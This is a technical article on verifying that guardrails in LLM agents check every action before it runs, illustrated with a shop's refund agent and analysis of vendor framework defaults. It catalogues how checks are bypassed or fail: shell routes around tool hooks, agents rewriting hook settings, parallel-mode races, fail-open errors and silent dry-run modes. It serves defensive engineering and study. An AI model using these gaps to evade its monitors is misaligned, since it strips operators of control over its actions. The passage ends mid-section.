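# Verifying that guardrails in LLM agents check every action before it runs

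## What it takes for a check to govern an action

An LLM agent combines a large language model, which produces text, with a program that carries out the actions the model proposes, such as sending emails, running code and changing records. People who deploy agents usually want these actions examined before they take effect, and the components that do this are called guardrails. A guardrail takes in a request, a proposed action or an output and returns a verdict, most often allow or deny. Architecture diagrams show it as a box between the agent and its tools. Whether the running system matches the diagram is a separate question from whether the guardrail's verdicts are good, and answering it requires facts about that system.

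The program around the model, known as the harness, sends it text and a list of tools, which are named functions and the arguments they accept. If the model's output contains a tool call, which is a structured request to run one of those functions with given arguments, the harness runs the function, adds the result to the text and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until the model outputs a final answer. According to *How tool use works*, Anthropic's documentation page for developers who use its Claude models, the model itself executes nothing; other code runs the operation. Guardrails are possible because ordinary code receives the request before it is executed and can drop it. An enforcement point is a place in the system where an action waits in this way for a verdict.

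Suppose an online shop's customer-service agent has a tool, issue_refund(order, amount), that pays money back through a payment service. The shop requires a manager's approval for refunds above 100 dollars. A customer writes that a 240-dollar coffee machine arrived broken, and the model outputs issue_refund(1001, 240). The request is well-formed, but the shop may not permit it. *LEANGUARD* (2026), which presents a guardrail for agents that change orders and issue refunds, distinguishes whether a request is well-formed from whether it is permitted, which may depend on the state of the backend, on a prior authorization, or on whether the agent already attempted the same operation. The text "issue_refund(1001, 240)" doesn't show whether a manager approved the payment or whether the shop already refunded that order.

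### Where a guardrail can stand

The shop could put its guardrail in any of six places. The choice determines what the guardrail can read and what it can still prevent.

| Position | What the guardrail can read | What it can still prevent |
|---|---|---|
| User's input | The customer's message | The agent's whole response, though no refund exists yet to examine |
| Tool call, in the harness | Tool name, order, amount, the conversation so far | The refund |
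| Tool's result | The payment service's reply | The reply reaching the model; the money has gone |
| Final answer | The text meant for the customer | The text; the money has gone |
| Network gateway | The request on its way to the tool's server | Refunds that travel through the gateway |
| Operating system | Files, processes, network addresses | Operations for which someone installed a blocking hook |

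Some systems occupy several of these positions. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) describes an Agentic Reference Monitor that evaluates every tool call before it runs and every result before it enters the model's context. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) puts checks at seven points in the agent's loop, from forming a plan to writing the audit record. A check at the audit end can report a refund but cannot stop it. Tallam's interventions also include rollback, which undoes an effect that has already happened and so can help with a payment but not with a sent email.

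*guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) compares the positions and finds that checks farther from the harness cover more actions but have less information about what each action means. A check in the harness has access to the tool's name, its arguments and the session. A gateway has access to the content of a request, but only if the request passes through it. A check in the kernel, the core of the operating system, has the widest reach, but it has access only to file paths, network endpoints and process history. These records include the activity of unrelated programs and don't show which tool or session caused an event. A kernel check can't distinguish a $24 refund from a $240 one, because both appear as a connection to the payment service's address.

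A check can run in the kernel and still be unable to block an action. On Linux, operators can attach small programs to kernel events through eBPF. *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (2026) notes that only one family of attachment points, the Linux Security Module hooks, lets such a program deny the action. The other kinds it discusses only allow an alert, though a diagram could easily show both in the same way.

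### Five conditions

Suppose the shop puts its guardrail on the tool call. For the guardrail to govern refunds, five things have to be true.

Coverage means that every action receives a verdict, whatever path it takes. This is hard to achieve because the tool call the designer had in mind is rarely the only way to produce the effect. If the shop's agent can also run shell commands, a script can contact the payment service directly without calling issue_refund. Toyoda and colleagues count 15 paths from a model's decision to an effect. In its guide to hooks, the user-defined checks that run at fixed points in its coding agent Claude Code, Anthropic warns that a hook on the file-editing tools does not fire when the model changes a file through a shell command. Anthropic also distinguishes client tools, which the developer's own code executes, from server tools such as web search, which run elsewhere.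 A check in the developer's harness cannot block server tool calls because the harness does not execute them.

The second condition, ordering, is that the check reaches its verdict before the action starts. Some agent frameworks run a guardrail in parallel with the agent to save time. A payment that takes 50 milliseconds can then finish before a check that takes 300, even if the check started first.

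A check must also be bound to the action, meaning that its verdict applies to exactly the action the system then executes. Security engineers call a failure of binding a time-of-check to time-of-use fault, in which something changes between the check and the execution. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026), a paper on web-browsing agents, describes a page that displays a harmless recipient while a person reviews a payment, then substitutes another when the payment is submitted. Its remedy is to record the recipient and amount at approval, compare them with the request that leaves the browser, and abort if they differ.

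An approval can also become invalid when the arguments stay the same but the state changes. For example, a guardrail approves issue_refund(1001, 240) because nobody has refunded order 1001. A colleague then refunds it by hand, the agent's refund goes out a second later, and the shop pays twice. *LEANGUARD* treats guardrailing as control over state transitions. On that view, this is a failure of binding, because the action includes its starting state and the guardrail approved a transition from a state that no longer holds. *Mind the Gap* (2025) studied such faults in LLM agents using 66 tasks. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) summarises the result: three countermeasures together reduced the share of executed runs with such a flaw only from 12% to 8%.

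The fourth condition is dependence, which means that the action would not have happened if the verdict had been "deny". The fifth is sensitivity, which means that the verdict changes when the relevant content of the request changes.

The first four fit into one sentence about an event log. For every executed action there is an allow verdict on that same action, which ended before the action began, and a deny in its place would have stopped the action. In symbols, with *a* ranging over executed actions and *v* over verdicts:

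∀*a* ∃*v*: subject(*v*) = *a* ∧ decision(*v*) = allow ∧ end(*v*) < start(*a*) ∧ [set decision(*v*) := deny ⇒ *a* does not occur]

Coverage means that *v* exists, binding means that its subject matches *a*, and ordering is the comparison of times. The part in square brackets is dependence. It differs from the other clauses because its ":=" stands for a verdict that somebody sets by hand, while the others describe verdicts that somebody observed.

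Here is a morning at the shop, with the guardrail's records and the payment service's records merged into one log.

```
09:00:01.10  guardrail  check begins   issue_refund(1001, 240)
09:00:01.35  guardrail  ALLOW          issue_refund(1001, 240)
09:00:01.40  payment    refund starts  order 1001, $240

09:05:12.80  payment    refund starts  order 1002, $180

09:10:30.05  guardrail  check begins   issue_refund(1003, 150)
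09:10:30.10  payment    refund starts  order 1003, $150
09:10:30.42  guardrail  ALLOW          issue_refund(1003, 150)

09:15:44.00  guardrail  check begins   issue_refund(1004, 80)
09:15:44.20  guardrail  ALLOW          issue_refund(1004, 80)
09:15:44.31  payment    refund starts  order 1004, $800

09:20:07.25  guardrail  check begins   issue_refund(1005, 130)
09:20:07.50  guardrail  ALLOW          issue_refund(1005, 130)
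09:20:07.58  payment    refund starts  order 1005, $130
```

Order 1001 has no problem. Order 1002 has no verdict, so coverage fails. Only the payment service's records show this failure, so a shop that kept only the guardrail's records would miss it. For order 1003, the guardrail's allow verdict was correct, but it arrived about a third of a second after the money left, too late to govern the payment. For order 1004, the guardrail approved 80 dollars, but the shop paid 800.

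For order 1005, the harness requested a verdict and logged it, then issued the refund regardless of the verdict because the programmer forgot the line that acts on a deny. This error can't be seen in the log, where the entries for 1005 and 1001 are identical apart from the numbers and the times.

### Why a log cannot establish dependence

To say that an action depends on a check is to say that the action would have been different, or would not have happened, without the check. Chinaei uses this idea for another purpose and takes it from Judea Pearl's work on causation, in which one event causes another if, without the first, the second would not have occurred or would have occurred differently. The shop's log records only what happened when the guardrail returned allow, so it doesn't show what would have happened otherwise.

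A log can show that payments don't depend on the guardrail's decision if it records a payment after the guardrail denied the same request. Fifty denials with no payment after any of them are encouraging, but they don't prove dependence. The payment service might have its own rule against large refunds without an approval number, in which case all fifty would have failed even with the guardrail removed. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how researchers trace agent runs, makes a related distinction between what happened in a run, what influenced the outcome, and what evidence supports it. Agent logs mostly record what happened. Establishing the other two takes further work, which for dependence means an intervention.

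To test whether a guardrail governs a refund, a tester can choose a refund that everything else in the system would let through, force the guardrail's verdict to deny, and check whether the refund still goes out. The tester then runs the same request with an allow verdict to confirm that the refund would otherwise have gone out. If only the verdict differs between the two runs and the refund goes out only in the allowed run, the payment depends on the verdict, at least on that path and in that configuration. Toyoda and colleagues build a modest form of this test into their measurements. Before a run starts, their program issues one action that the policy must deny, and it continues only if the enforcement point refuses the action and a record of the refusal appears. They also count a denial only when a separate record from the kernel confirms that the effect is absent.

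### A check that ran, and a verdict that is right

Sensitivity is not part of the formula because it compares verdicts across requests and so is not a property of any single event. The other four conditions are of little use without it. A guardrail that allows every request can have perfect coverage, ordering, binding and dependence. Each refund waits for its verdict, the verdict is about that refund, and a deny would stop it, but the guardrail never returns one.

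A sensitivity test changes one part of a request and checks whether the verdict changes only when it should. Raising the amount from 90 dollars to 900 with the approval field empty should flip the verdict, but changing the customer's tone from polite to furious should not. Guardrails that classify text can do the reverse. *AgentTrust* (2026) makes this criticism of Llama Guard, a family of small models used to screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs. It says Llama Guard's verdict on a command that deletes an entire disk will depend on the surrounding text, when what matters is that the deletion is irreversible.

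Sensitivity does not guarantee correctness. Suppose someone at the shop typed 1000 instead of 100 in the rule. The guardrail's verdict would still depend on the amount of every refund and come in time to stop it, but the refund for the 240-dollar coffee machine would go through without an approval. All five conditions would hold, and the verdict would still be wrong. Toyoda and colleagues make the same distinction in their results, where "checked" means only that the action's channel crosses an enforcement point and implies nothing about the decision made there.

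A check can also be accurate but fail to test whether an action is permitted. Taneja and Weber (2026), in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, examined 66,192 published versions of "skills", packages of instructions that an agent can install and follow. They found 705 that three scanners and an AI judge had all rated clean but that tell the agent to do something many operators forbid, such as fetching a script from the internet and running it in one step. One publisher accounts for 506 of the 705. In a hand audit of 100 of them, none of the correct detections carried any marker of malicious intent. The scanners did well at judging whether a skill was malicious, but they weren't built to determine whether a particular operator permits a particular action on a particular machine. Similarly, a filter that correctly finds nothing abusive in a customer's message has not checked whether a refund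 is allowed.

High accuracy doesn't show that a check meets the first four conditions either. Even if a vendor shows that a classifier catches 99% of bad requests on a benchmark, a harness can still call that classifier after a payment has gone through.

### The reference monitor

Computer security faced the same problem in the early 1970s, when the US Air Force wanted people with different clearances to share one computer. Its planners worried that a user with legitimate access could write programs to get around the controls. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported a panel's answer, the reference monitor, which checks every reference by any program to any data, program or device against a list of what the user may do. The panel required the mechanism to be tamperproof, to be invoked every time, and to be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.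 Anderson explains that without the third requirement, nobody can know whether the mechanism meets the first two.

Anderson reads "always invoked" more strictly than the phrase suggests. If the system suspends the check for some group of programs, those programs become part of the security mechanism, and they too must be tamper-proof and small enough to analyse. He applied this to a commercial machine of the day. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own region of memory, and that check worked. But to read or write anything, the program had to call the operating system's supervisor, which mostly ran with the confinement switched off, so a program could get around the check through the supervisor. The supervisor therefore counted as part of the mechanism, and at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was far too large to verify.

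In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* gave the second requirement the name it still has, complete mediation. This is the principle that "every access to every object must be checked for authority", including during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. The paper advises scepticism about proposals to save time by reusing the result of an earlier check, because a change in authority makes the stored result wrong until someone updates it. In the shop, a guardrail might store "allow" for issue_refund(1001, 240) and return it when the agent makes the same call an hour later. By then, the manager may have withdrawn the approval, or the shop may have already paid the refund.

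These texts do not list ordering, binding and dependence as separate requirements, perhaps because the hardware supplied them. In Saltzer and Schroeder's basic example, the check is extra circuitry between processor and memory, so a reference cannot reach the memory without passing through it. An agent's guardrail is generally a separate program. Taneja and Weber measured a median delay of 67.6 milliseconds per tool call for theirs, nearly all of it spent starting a process and passing messages. When the check and the action are separate programs, somebody has to make sure that the action waits for the check, uses the same arguments that were checked, and runs only if the check allows it.

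To handle mistakes in the check itself, the 1975 paper also recommends denying access unless permission has been given. A mistake in a mechanism that grants permission tends to cause a refusal, which users quickly complain about, whereas a mistake in one that allows access unless it finds a reason to refuse tends to let access through without anyone noticing. Engineers now say a system fails closed if the action stops when the check breaks or times out, and fails open if the action goes ahead. Tallam's architecture is designed to fail closed, but Claude Code's command hooks fail open for most errors. According to Anthropic's documentation, a hook blocks an action by exiting with code 2 or returning an explicit denial. If it exits with any other error code, the action proceeds and a notice appears in the transcript.

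According to both texts, using a system is an unreliable way to find its gaps. Saltzer and Schroeder point out that ordinary use does not include attempts on improper access paths, so unwanted paths stay hidden. Anderson held that even when a team hired to attack the system fails, the system's security remains unknown.

### Caller and check

A learned component, meaning one whose behaviour comes from training and not from written rules, can serve as the check or as the part that calls it. In the first design, the harness's code passes every refund to a model, which returns a verdict. In the second, the prompt instructs the agent's own model to run a tool such as check_refund_policy before issue_refund, so the check runs only if the model calls it.

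People use "AI guardrails" both for model-based checks that code calls and for code-based checks that a model chooses to call, though the two put different conditions at risk. Claude Code's hooks can be an example of the first. Anthropic offers hooks for things that must always happen and should not rely on the model choosing to do them, so code calls them. But a hook can itself consist of a prompt, which the program sends to a Claude model for a yes or no. Coverage and ordering then depend on the code, and sensitivity depends on the training of the model that answers. In the second arrangement, the check might be five lines of correct code that deny any refund above 100 dollars without an approval. It catches every such refund it is given, but has no effect when the model's output goes straight to issue_refund.

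A diagram can show the same arrow from "policy check" to "refund" whether code or a model controls the order of the steps. An Anthropic engineering post on building agents distinguishes workflows, where predefined code paths connect models and tools, from agents, where the model directs its own process and use of tools. If code controls the order, every run that reaches the payment step has already run the check, and anyone with the source can confirm this. If a model controls it, the arrow describes what the model usually does. A model that runs the check 99% of the time would leave about 100 of 10,000 refunds unchecked. Those refunds are unlikely to be a random sample, because the model's output depends on the text it receives, and customers write some of that text.

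Anderson's rule also leads to the same conclusion. If a model can skip the check, it is part of the security mechanism, so it would have to be tamper-proof and small enough to analyze completely. A language model that reads strangers' emails is not tamper-proof, and nobody knows how to make one small enough for complete analysis.

A check written into code covers only the execution path it is on, and only while the code stays unchanged. Taneja and Weber acknowledge this limit in their own gate, OATS. They kept models out of its decision path, partly because an attacker could write text to sway a model's decision. But the gate is a hook on the same machine as the agent it governs. If the agent can run shell commands, it can rewrite the settings file that installs the hook, or reach a tool by a route that bypasses it. They conclude that tamper resistance in Anderson's sense would require putting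 the monitor outside the agent's reach. For a locally installed hook, that means protection by the operating system, which OATS does not yet have.

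## What framework documentation and code say about when checks run

Most developers don't write their own harness but use a framework, a library that already contains the loop between model and tools. The framework's default settings determine when a guardrail runs unless the developer changes them. The vendor's documentation and sample code are therefore the easiest evidence to get about which actions a guardrail checks and whether it checks them before they run. Anyone can read them before building anything, and vendors often state openly in them what a check misses.

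### Parallel by default

OpenAI's Agents SDK, a framework with versions in Python and JavaScript, has three kinds of guardrail. Input guardrails check the user's message, output guardrails check the agent's final answer, and tool guardrails wrap a single tool and check its arguments or result. A guardrail stops a run by triggering what OpenAI calls a tripwire, which raises an error.

According to OpenAI's *Guardrails* page for JavaScript developers, the SDK starts input guardrails and the agent together by default, so the model may already have used tokens or run tools by the time a guardrail triggers. Setting `runInParallel` to false turns on a blocking mode, in which the guardrail finishes first and a denied request never reaches the model. The Python edition of *Guardrails* describes the same two modes, with the same default and the same warning.

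Suppose the online shop uses an input guardrail to screen customers' messages for refund fraud, and a fraudulent message arrives. The timings below are invented.

```
          parallel (default)               blocking
  0 ms    guardrail and agent start        guardrail starts
600 ms    model calls issue_refund         (agent still waiting)
700 ms    refund complete                  (agent still waiting)
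900 ms    guardrail: DENY, run halts       guardrail: DENY, agent never starts
```

In the parallel column, the guardrail reached the right verdict and the SDK raised the right error, but 200 milliseconds after the 240 dollars had been sent, so the customer gets the money despite the refusal.

Blocking mode adds time to every legitimate request. Let *g* be the time the guardrail takes and *a* the time the agent takes to finish its work. A parallel run takes max(*g*, *a*), because both must finish, and a blocking run takes *g* + *a*, so blocking adds min(*g*, *a*). If the guardrail needs 900 milliseconds and the agent needs 1,300 to issue a refund and write its reply, the customer waits 1,300 milliseconds in parallel mode and 2,200 in blocking mode.

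Parallel mode does stop some refunds. A deny arrives in time whenever *g*, the guardrail's response time, is less than *c*, the time of the model's first tool call. If *c* is 600 milliseconds, a guardrail that responds in 300 milliseconds on a developer's laptop appears to block everything. Under heavy load, the same guardrail might take 900 milliseconds, and its deny would arrive too late to stop the call. The code and configuration are the same in both cases, so a tester who wants to expose the race has to slow the check down on purpose.

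Setting one flag fixes the ordering but doesn't bind the check to the action, because an input guardrail checks the customer's message. A polite and truthful message about a broken coffee machine should pass, and the model can still respond with a refund that needs a manager's approval. A tool guardrail on issue_refund would check the refund itself. If it only has to compare the amount with 100 dollars and look for an approval number, it might take 5 milliseconds, and it would add no delay to conversations in which nobody asks for money.

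### How the blocking mode arrived

Developers found the race before the SDK offered a way to avoid it. In spring 2025 a developer with the username rach (2025) submitted a pull request, a proposed change to a project's code, to make the agent wait for its guardrail. An OpenAI maintainer closed it on 1 April. The maintainer explained that anyone who wanted that order could run the check in ordinary code and start the agent only if it passed. When asked why the agent started before the check finished, the maintainer said it was to reduce latency, since the agent has already made progress by the time the check passes.

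The workaround works because an if-statement in front of the agent enforces the order that the default doesn't. But developers have to know they need it, and rach, who had evidently expected different behavior, said, "I can work around it, now that I know the behavior."

A user of version 0.1.0 also reported that tools still ran after a guardrail had triggered. Pull request 1986, by RVV-karma (2025), added the blocking mode and the `run_in_parallel` setting, and left parallel as the default. OpenAI merged it and released it in version 0.6.0 of the Python SDK. In a separate documentation pull request, RVV-karma gave cost and preventing race conditions as reasons to choose blocking.

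Keeping the default makes sense for the use in OpenAI's examples, where a cheap model checks whether a customer is asking an expensive model to do math homework. If the check finishes too late, the company has wasted some tokens. The default makes much less sense for an agent that can move money, and the SDK can't detect which kind of agent a developer is building. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a newer guide, advises blocking when starting the main agent carries too much cost or risk.

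The sample code also matters because developers copy it. The input guardrails in both JavaScript examples set `runInParallel` to false. The Python example in *Guardrails* leaves the setting out, so a developer who copies it gets parallel mode by default.

### Handoffs and exempt tools

Larger systems often divide work among several agents. In a handoff, one agent passes the conversation to another, which continues it. In OpenAI's framework, input guardrails run only for the first agent in the chain, and output guardrails run only for the agent that produces the final output.

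The shop might use three agents. A front-desk agent reads the message and hands it to a refunds agent, which issues the refund and hands the conversation to a third agent that writes the reply. Only the refunds agent can lose money, so a careful developer attaches an input guardrail and an output guardrail to it. Neither guardrail runs, because the refunds agent is neither the first nor the last agent. Both guardrails are still in the source code, and a diagram drawn from it would show them in the right place.

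For workflows of this kind OpenAI recommends putting the check next to the tool that causes the effect. A tool guardrail runs whenever an agent invokes the tool it is attached to, whichever agent that is. But it works only on function tools, the ones a developer defines in their own code. The Python edition of *Guardrails* names the exceptions:

- hosted tools: web search, file search, the code interpreter, image generation, and tools on servers that OpenAI's side contacts through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside tools;
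- built-in execution tools, which control a computer, run shell commands or apply patches to files;
- the handoff itself, which looks like a function call to the model but travels through separate code;
- an agent that another agent calls as a tool, for which the SDK does not directly expose the guardrail options.

The JavaScript documentation from OpenAI has the same exclusions for handoffs, hosted tools, built-in execution tools and agents used as tools.

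Shell commands and computer control are among the most consequential things an agent can do, but the mechanism OpenAI recommends for checking consequential actions doesn't cover them. If the refunds agent also has the shell tool, it could reach the payment service through the shell without triggering the guardrail on issue_refund. If the shop moves its refund function to a hosted MCP server, the tool guardrail no longer applies to it, even though the function does the same thing as before.

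Approvals are a separate mechanism. A developer marks a tool with `needsApproval`, and when the model calls that tool, the SDK records an interruption instead of executing it. The run then pauses, with the call held in a saved state, until the application approves or rejects it. This is the strongest promise about ordering in the SDK's documentation, because the call does not execute before that decision. OpenAI states that approvals also work after a handoff and inside an agent that serves as another agent's tool.

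Developers can store the state of a paused run and resume it when the decision arrives, perhaps the next morning. The saved arguments will still be the ones the manager reviewed, but the order may have changed overnight, so the code that issues the refund would have to check the order again.

### Google's gateway

Google's semantic governance policies check tool calls before the model's response reaches the agent. The policies, which were in preview in November 2026, let a company write rules in plain English, for example that no agent may process refunds above 75 dollars automatically. According to Google Cloud's *Semantic governance overview*, the agent's requests to its model travel through a network component called Agent Gateway. When the model's response contains a tool call, the gateway intercepts the response and sends the call, the rules and the conversation to a policy engine, where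 a second language model judges whether the call complies with the rules and matches what the user asked for. If the call fails either test, the engine replaces it with a denial message before the response continues to the agent.

That design checks every response it handles before the harness receives it, so the harness can't issue the refund early. In OpenAI's parallel mode, by contrast, the harness already has the tool call while the guardrail is still running.

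Coverage depends on how the agent and gateway are set up. Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies* requires an agent to be deployed with a particular type of identity and a gateway setting. Neither can be added to a running agent, so an agent that lacks either must be redeployed. The authorization policy that connects the engine to the gateway also lists request paths, one for each supported way of calling a model. If a request matches none of them, the result is what Google Cloud's troubleshooting table calls "No verdict at all". The supported paths include OpenAI's Chat Completions interface but not its Responses interface, so a team that switches to Responses could lose its guardrail in what looks like a routine upgrade.

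Checks can also be missed when an application streams the model's output. Many applications do this, receiving the output piece by piece as the model generates it, so that users see text immediately. The policy engine doesn't support streaming, so a streamed call gets either an error or no verdict. The remedy is to turn streaming off. An error is visible, but if there is no verdict, a tool call that reaches the agent can run unchecked without the user noticing.

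OpenAI's approvals don't have this gap because they hold back the tool call but let the text through. OpenAI tells developers to let a paused stream settle, resolve the pending approvals and resume. A check at the tool starts with a complete call, whereas a check on the model's output must wait for the complete response before it can judge one.

The position also limits what Google's engine can consider. Deepti Sehrawat, a Google engineer, explained in Help Net Security's *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* that the judge works from the conversation, the agent's instructions and the policies, and that companies should put any facts a policy depends on into those instructions. This is easy for a fixed date but harder for a refund, where the relevant fact may be in the shop's database, such as a colleague having refunded the order by hand a minute ago.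 Sehrawat also warned that verdicts may vary because a language model produces them, which is a problem for sensitivity more than for ordering.

### Checks that somebody has to register

Amazon Bedrock Guardrails screens the prompts that go into a model and the responses that come out, and a company can make it mandatory for every model call in an account. AWS's *Extend Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to Tool Interactions Using the Strands Agents SDK* points out that this leaves tool arguments unchecked between the model's decision and the tool's execution. It proposes three checkpoints, built as hooks in the agent framework Strands, that run before the agent begins, before each tool call, and after each tool returns.

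The checkpoint before the tool call is the one that could stop a refund, because the hook cancels the call before it runs if the guardrail flags a problem. But the sample code sends an argument to the guardrail only if the argument is text. In issue_refund(1001, 240) both arguments are numbers, so the hook runs without sending anything to the guardrail and lets the refund through. It would do the same for a refund of 240,000. A log of hook activity would show that the checkpoint ran before the payment, but not whether the guardrail checked the amount.

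AWS describes the checkpoint before the agent begins as a check on user input and on data from other agents, tool servers and document searches, but the sample checks only the text in the most recent user message. This is not a defect in Strands, and a developer could extend the sample in a few lines. Still, developers who say they implemented the three checkpoints may have implemented quite different amounts of checking.

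Hooks also have to be registered. A developer passes them to the agent when creating it, and they run automatically from then on. An agent created without them has no checkpoints, even if the hook's code is in the same folder. The account-wide rule that makes Bedrock Guardrails mandatory covers model calls, so it wouldn't catch a missing hook.

NVIDIA's toolkit, NeMo Guardrails, also depends on a configuration file. *Guardrails Configuration* divides its checks, called rails, into input, output, dialog, retrieval and execution rails. Execution rails trigger before and after the system invokes an action, so only these rails could hold a refund. According to NVIDIA, the `rails` section of the file defines which guardrails are active, and in the *Guardrail Catalog* the first step for using one of the ready-made output checks is to add its name there. NVIDIA does not directly state that a written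 check won't run unless it is listed, but this is a fairly safe inference.

NeMo raises an exception when it loads a configuration that lists the ready-made output check but lacks the prompt that check needs. NeMo also has an engine called IORails that runs a short list of safety checks in parallel. If a configuration includes anything else, NeMo only emits a warning and falls back to another engine, unless developers set `require_iorails` to stop the program from starting. The checks that NVIDIA lists for IORails cover unsafe content, off-topic requests and attempts to talk the model out of its rules. All of them examine input or output text rather than actions.

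Coding agents come with their own checks, such as the Claude Code hooks described earlier, but other products that use the same model don't get them. OpenAI warns that applications built with its Agents SDK do not inherit Auto-review, a feature of its coding agent Codex. A team that has seen Auto-review work in Codex may well assume that an agent it builds with the SDK has it too.

The table compares these checks as their vendors describe them. The AWS row describes the sample code.

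| Check | What is checked | When | What is left out | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, input guardrail | The user's message | Alongside the agent, or before it in blocking mode | Every agent after the first | Parallel |
| OpenAI, output guardrail | The final answer | After the agent finishes | Every agent before the last; all tool effects | Runs only if attached to the agent |
| OpenAI, tool guardrail | Arguments and results of a function tool | Before and after the tool runs | Handoffs, hosted tools, shell, computer and patch tools | Runs only if attached to the tool |
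| OpenAI, approval | A pending tool call | Before the tool runs | Tools not marked for approval | Pauses until the application decides |
| Google Cloud, semantic governance | Tool calls in the model's response | Before the response reaches the agent | Streamed responses, unlisted request paths, agents outside the gateway | User-intent check on |
| AWS, Strands hooks | Latest user message, text arguments, text results | Before the agent, before the tool, after the tool | Numeric and nested arguments | All tools, once registered |
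| NVIDIA, execution rail | An action | Before and after the action | Rails missing from the configuration | Only listed rails are active |
| Claude Code, hook | Tool calls the hook is set to match | Before the tool runs | The same effect through another tool | Action proceeds after most hook errors |

### When the guardrail itself breaks

Defaults for handling errors differ as much as defaults for timing. OpenAI publishes a library called Guardrails, separate from the Agents SDK. If one of its checks fails to execute, the library by default reports that the tripwire did not trigger, and the run continues. OpenAI calls this "Fail-Safe Mode", although security engineers would say that the check fails open. The documentation gives an invalid model name as an example of such a failure, so a typo in a configuration file can make a guardrail permit everything. Setting `raise_guardrail_errors=True`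 makes the library raise an exception instead.

For agents that do authorized cybersecurity work, however, OpenAI tells developers to fail closed if a review times out or becomes unavailable. Google's sample gateway configuration sets `failOpen` to false, so developers who copy it get that setting. The AWS sample doesn't handle the case where the guardrail service doesn't respond, so the result depends on what Strands does with an exception inside a hook.

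### What the samples do when somebody runs them

The prose and code on a documentation page can disagree. In the JavaScript edition of OpenAI's guardrails page, the example that should block homework requests triggers its tripwire when the checking model classifies the message as *not* homework. If the model correctly classifies the sample question as homework, the tripwire doesn't trigger, and the program prints a message that this is unexpected. The newer guide gets the comparison right, but both pages describe the example the same way, so the difference is visible only in the code.

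In the newer guide's approval example, the SDK correctly pauses the run when the agent tries to cancel an order. The sample code then loops through the pending requests, prints "Approval required" for each one, and approves it. This is fine for demonstrating how to resume a run, but if a developer copies it into a product without replacing the loop, the run will still pause before each cancellation and no person will review it.

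Documentation is therefore much more useful for refuting a claim about a deployment than for supporting one. If a company uses the default setting and claims that an input guardrail in the Agents SDK holds every action, OpenAI's own warning is enough to reject the claim. If the company replies that it uses blocking mode, the documentation confirms only that this mode exists. Someone still has to check whether the installed version has it, whether the flag is set on that guardrail, whether the agent comes first in the chain, and whether the actions that matter go through tools the guardrails cover. Most of those facts are in the company's source code and configuration, and some change with each release.

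A few of the settings that determine whether a check can block an action are in neither the agent's code nor the company's policies. Google's policy engine has a dry-run mode, which evaluates every tool call and logs the verdict without blocking any calls. This is a sensible way to try out new rules, and an administrator can turn it on by changing one value in the gateway's settings, without touching the agent's code. Google Cloud's sample log entry has fields for the verdict, the rationale and the number of tokens used, but none for whether the engine was enforcing its verdicts. An auditor could review the agent's source, the company's policies and a log of well-reasoned refund denials without learning that every denied refund had been issued.

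## Static analysis and formal proof

Static analysis examines a program's source code, or a model extracted from it, without running the program. It can be used to study every run an agent could make, including runs nobody has tried. For a guardrail, the goal is to show that every path from the start of the program to a sensitive tool passes through the check.

Security researchers tried this on the Linux kernel in 2002. Xiaolan Zhang, Antony Edwards and Trent Jaeger used static analysis to check whether Linux Security Module hooks, which can deny an action, ran before every sensitive operation. Their tool added labels to the types in the kernel's C code. An object such as an open file was labeled "unchecked" until a hook changed the label to "checked", and functions that performed sensitive operations accepted only checked objects. If an unchecked object could reach one of these functions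 by any path, the tool reported a type error. The analysis found gaps in the hooks' placement, and the researchers showed that an attacker could exploit one of them.

### Searching a graph for a way around the check

Several agent frameworks have developers define the agent's work as a graph whose nodes are steps and whose edges are permitted transitions. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that extracts such graphs from four frameworks and checks them for defects. In LangGraph, developers add nodes and edges explicitly, so the program can mostly copy them. In CrewAI, developers write a list of tasks, and the program infers the edges from a setting that makes the tasks sequential or hierarchical. In Microsoft's AutoGen, agents take turns in a group chat, and the program derives the edges from the order of speakers. Google's Agent Development Kit nests agents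 inside sequential, parallel and loop agents, and the program flattens the nesting into one graph.

Each node in the extracted graph has a type, such as entry, exit, tool, LLM, router or human. Tool nodes include the names of their tools. A human node is a step where a person must respond. Agentproof has a weak and a strong test for human approval. The weak test passes if the graph contains a human node anywhere. The strong test takes a set of sensitive tools and passes only if every path from the entry to any of those tools goes through a human node.

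Suppose the online shop gives refunds above 100 dollars their own tool, issue_large_refund, and wants a manager to approve each one. Its agent has six nodes:

```
start               →  read_message
read_message        →  route
route               →  human_approval        (ordinary requests)
route               →  issue_large_refund    (requests marked urgent)
human_approval      →  issue_large_refund
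issue_large_refund  →  end
```

The edge added for urgent requests lets urgent refunds skip human_approval. The graph still passes the weak test, which checks only that the human_approval node exists.

For the strong test, Agentproof deletes every human node and its edges, then searches outward from the entry. If the search still reaches a sensitive tool, Agentproof reports the path. It doesn't list all the paths because a graph with a loop has infinitely many.

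```
delete human_approval
from start           reach read_message
from read_message    reach route
from route           reach issue_large_refund    (sensitive: report)
```

This works because a path that avoids all human nodes survives the deletion, so the search will find it. If the search finds nothing, every path to the tool passes through a human node. The search takes time proportional to the number of nodes and edges. The report includes the offending path, here start → read_message → route → issue_large_refund, so the developer can see which edge to remove.

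Once the shop removes the urgent edge, the graph passes the strong test, which establishes coverage and ordering for the paths in the graph but not dependence. The only edge out of human_approval leads to the refund, so the refund goes out even if the manager clicks no, unless the code inside human_approval stops the run. The test doesn't establish binding either. The graph contains no amounts, so a manager could approve 240 dollars and the next node could pay 2,400.

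### Running a rule about order against the graph

Suppose the shop adds an edge from issue_large_refund back to itself so the agent can retry after a timeout. The graph still passes the strong test, since no refund can happen before an approval. But if the first refund went through, the retry sends a second one on the same approval. The shop needs a rule that each refund uses up one approval.

An analyzer can turn such a rule into a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that changes state as events arrive. This one needs three:

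| State | After an approval | After a refund |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting | Approved | Violated |
| Approved | Approved | Waiting |
| Violated | Violated | Violated |

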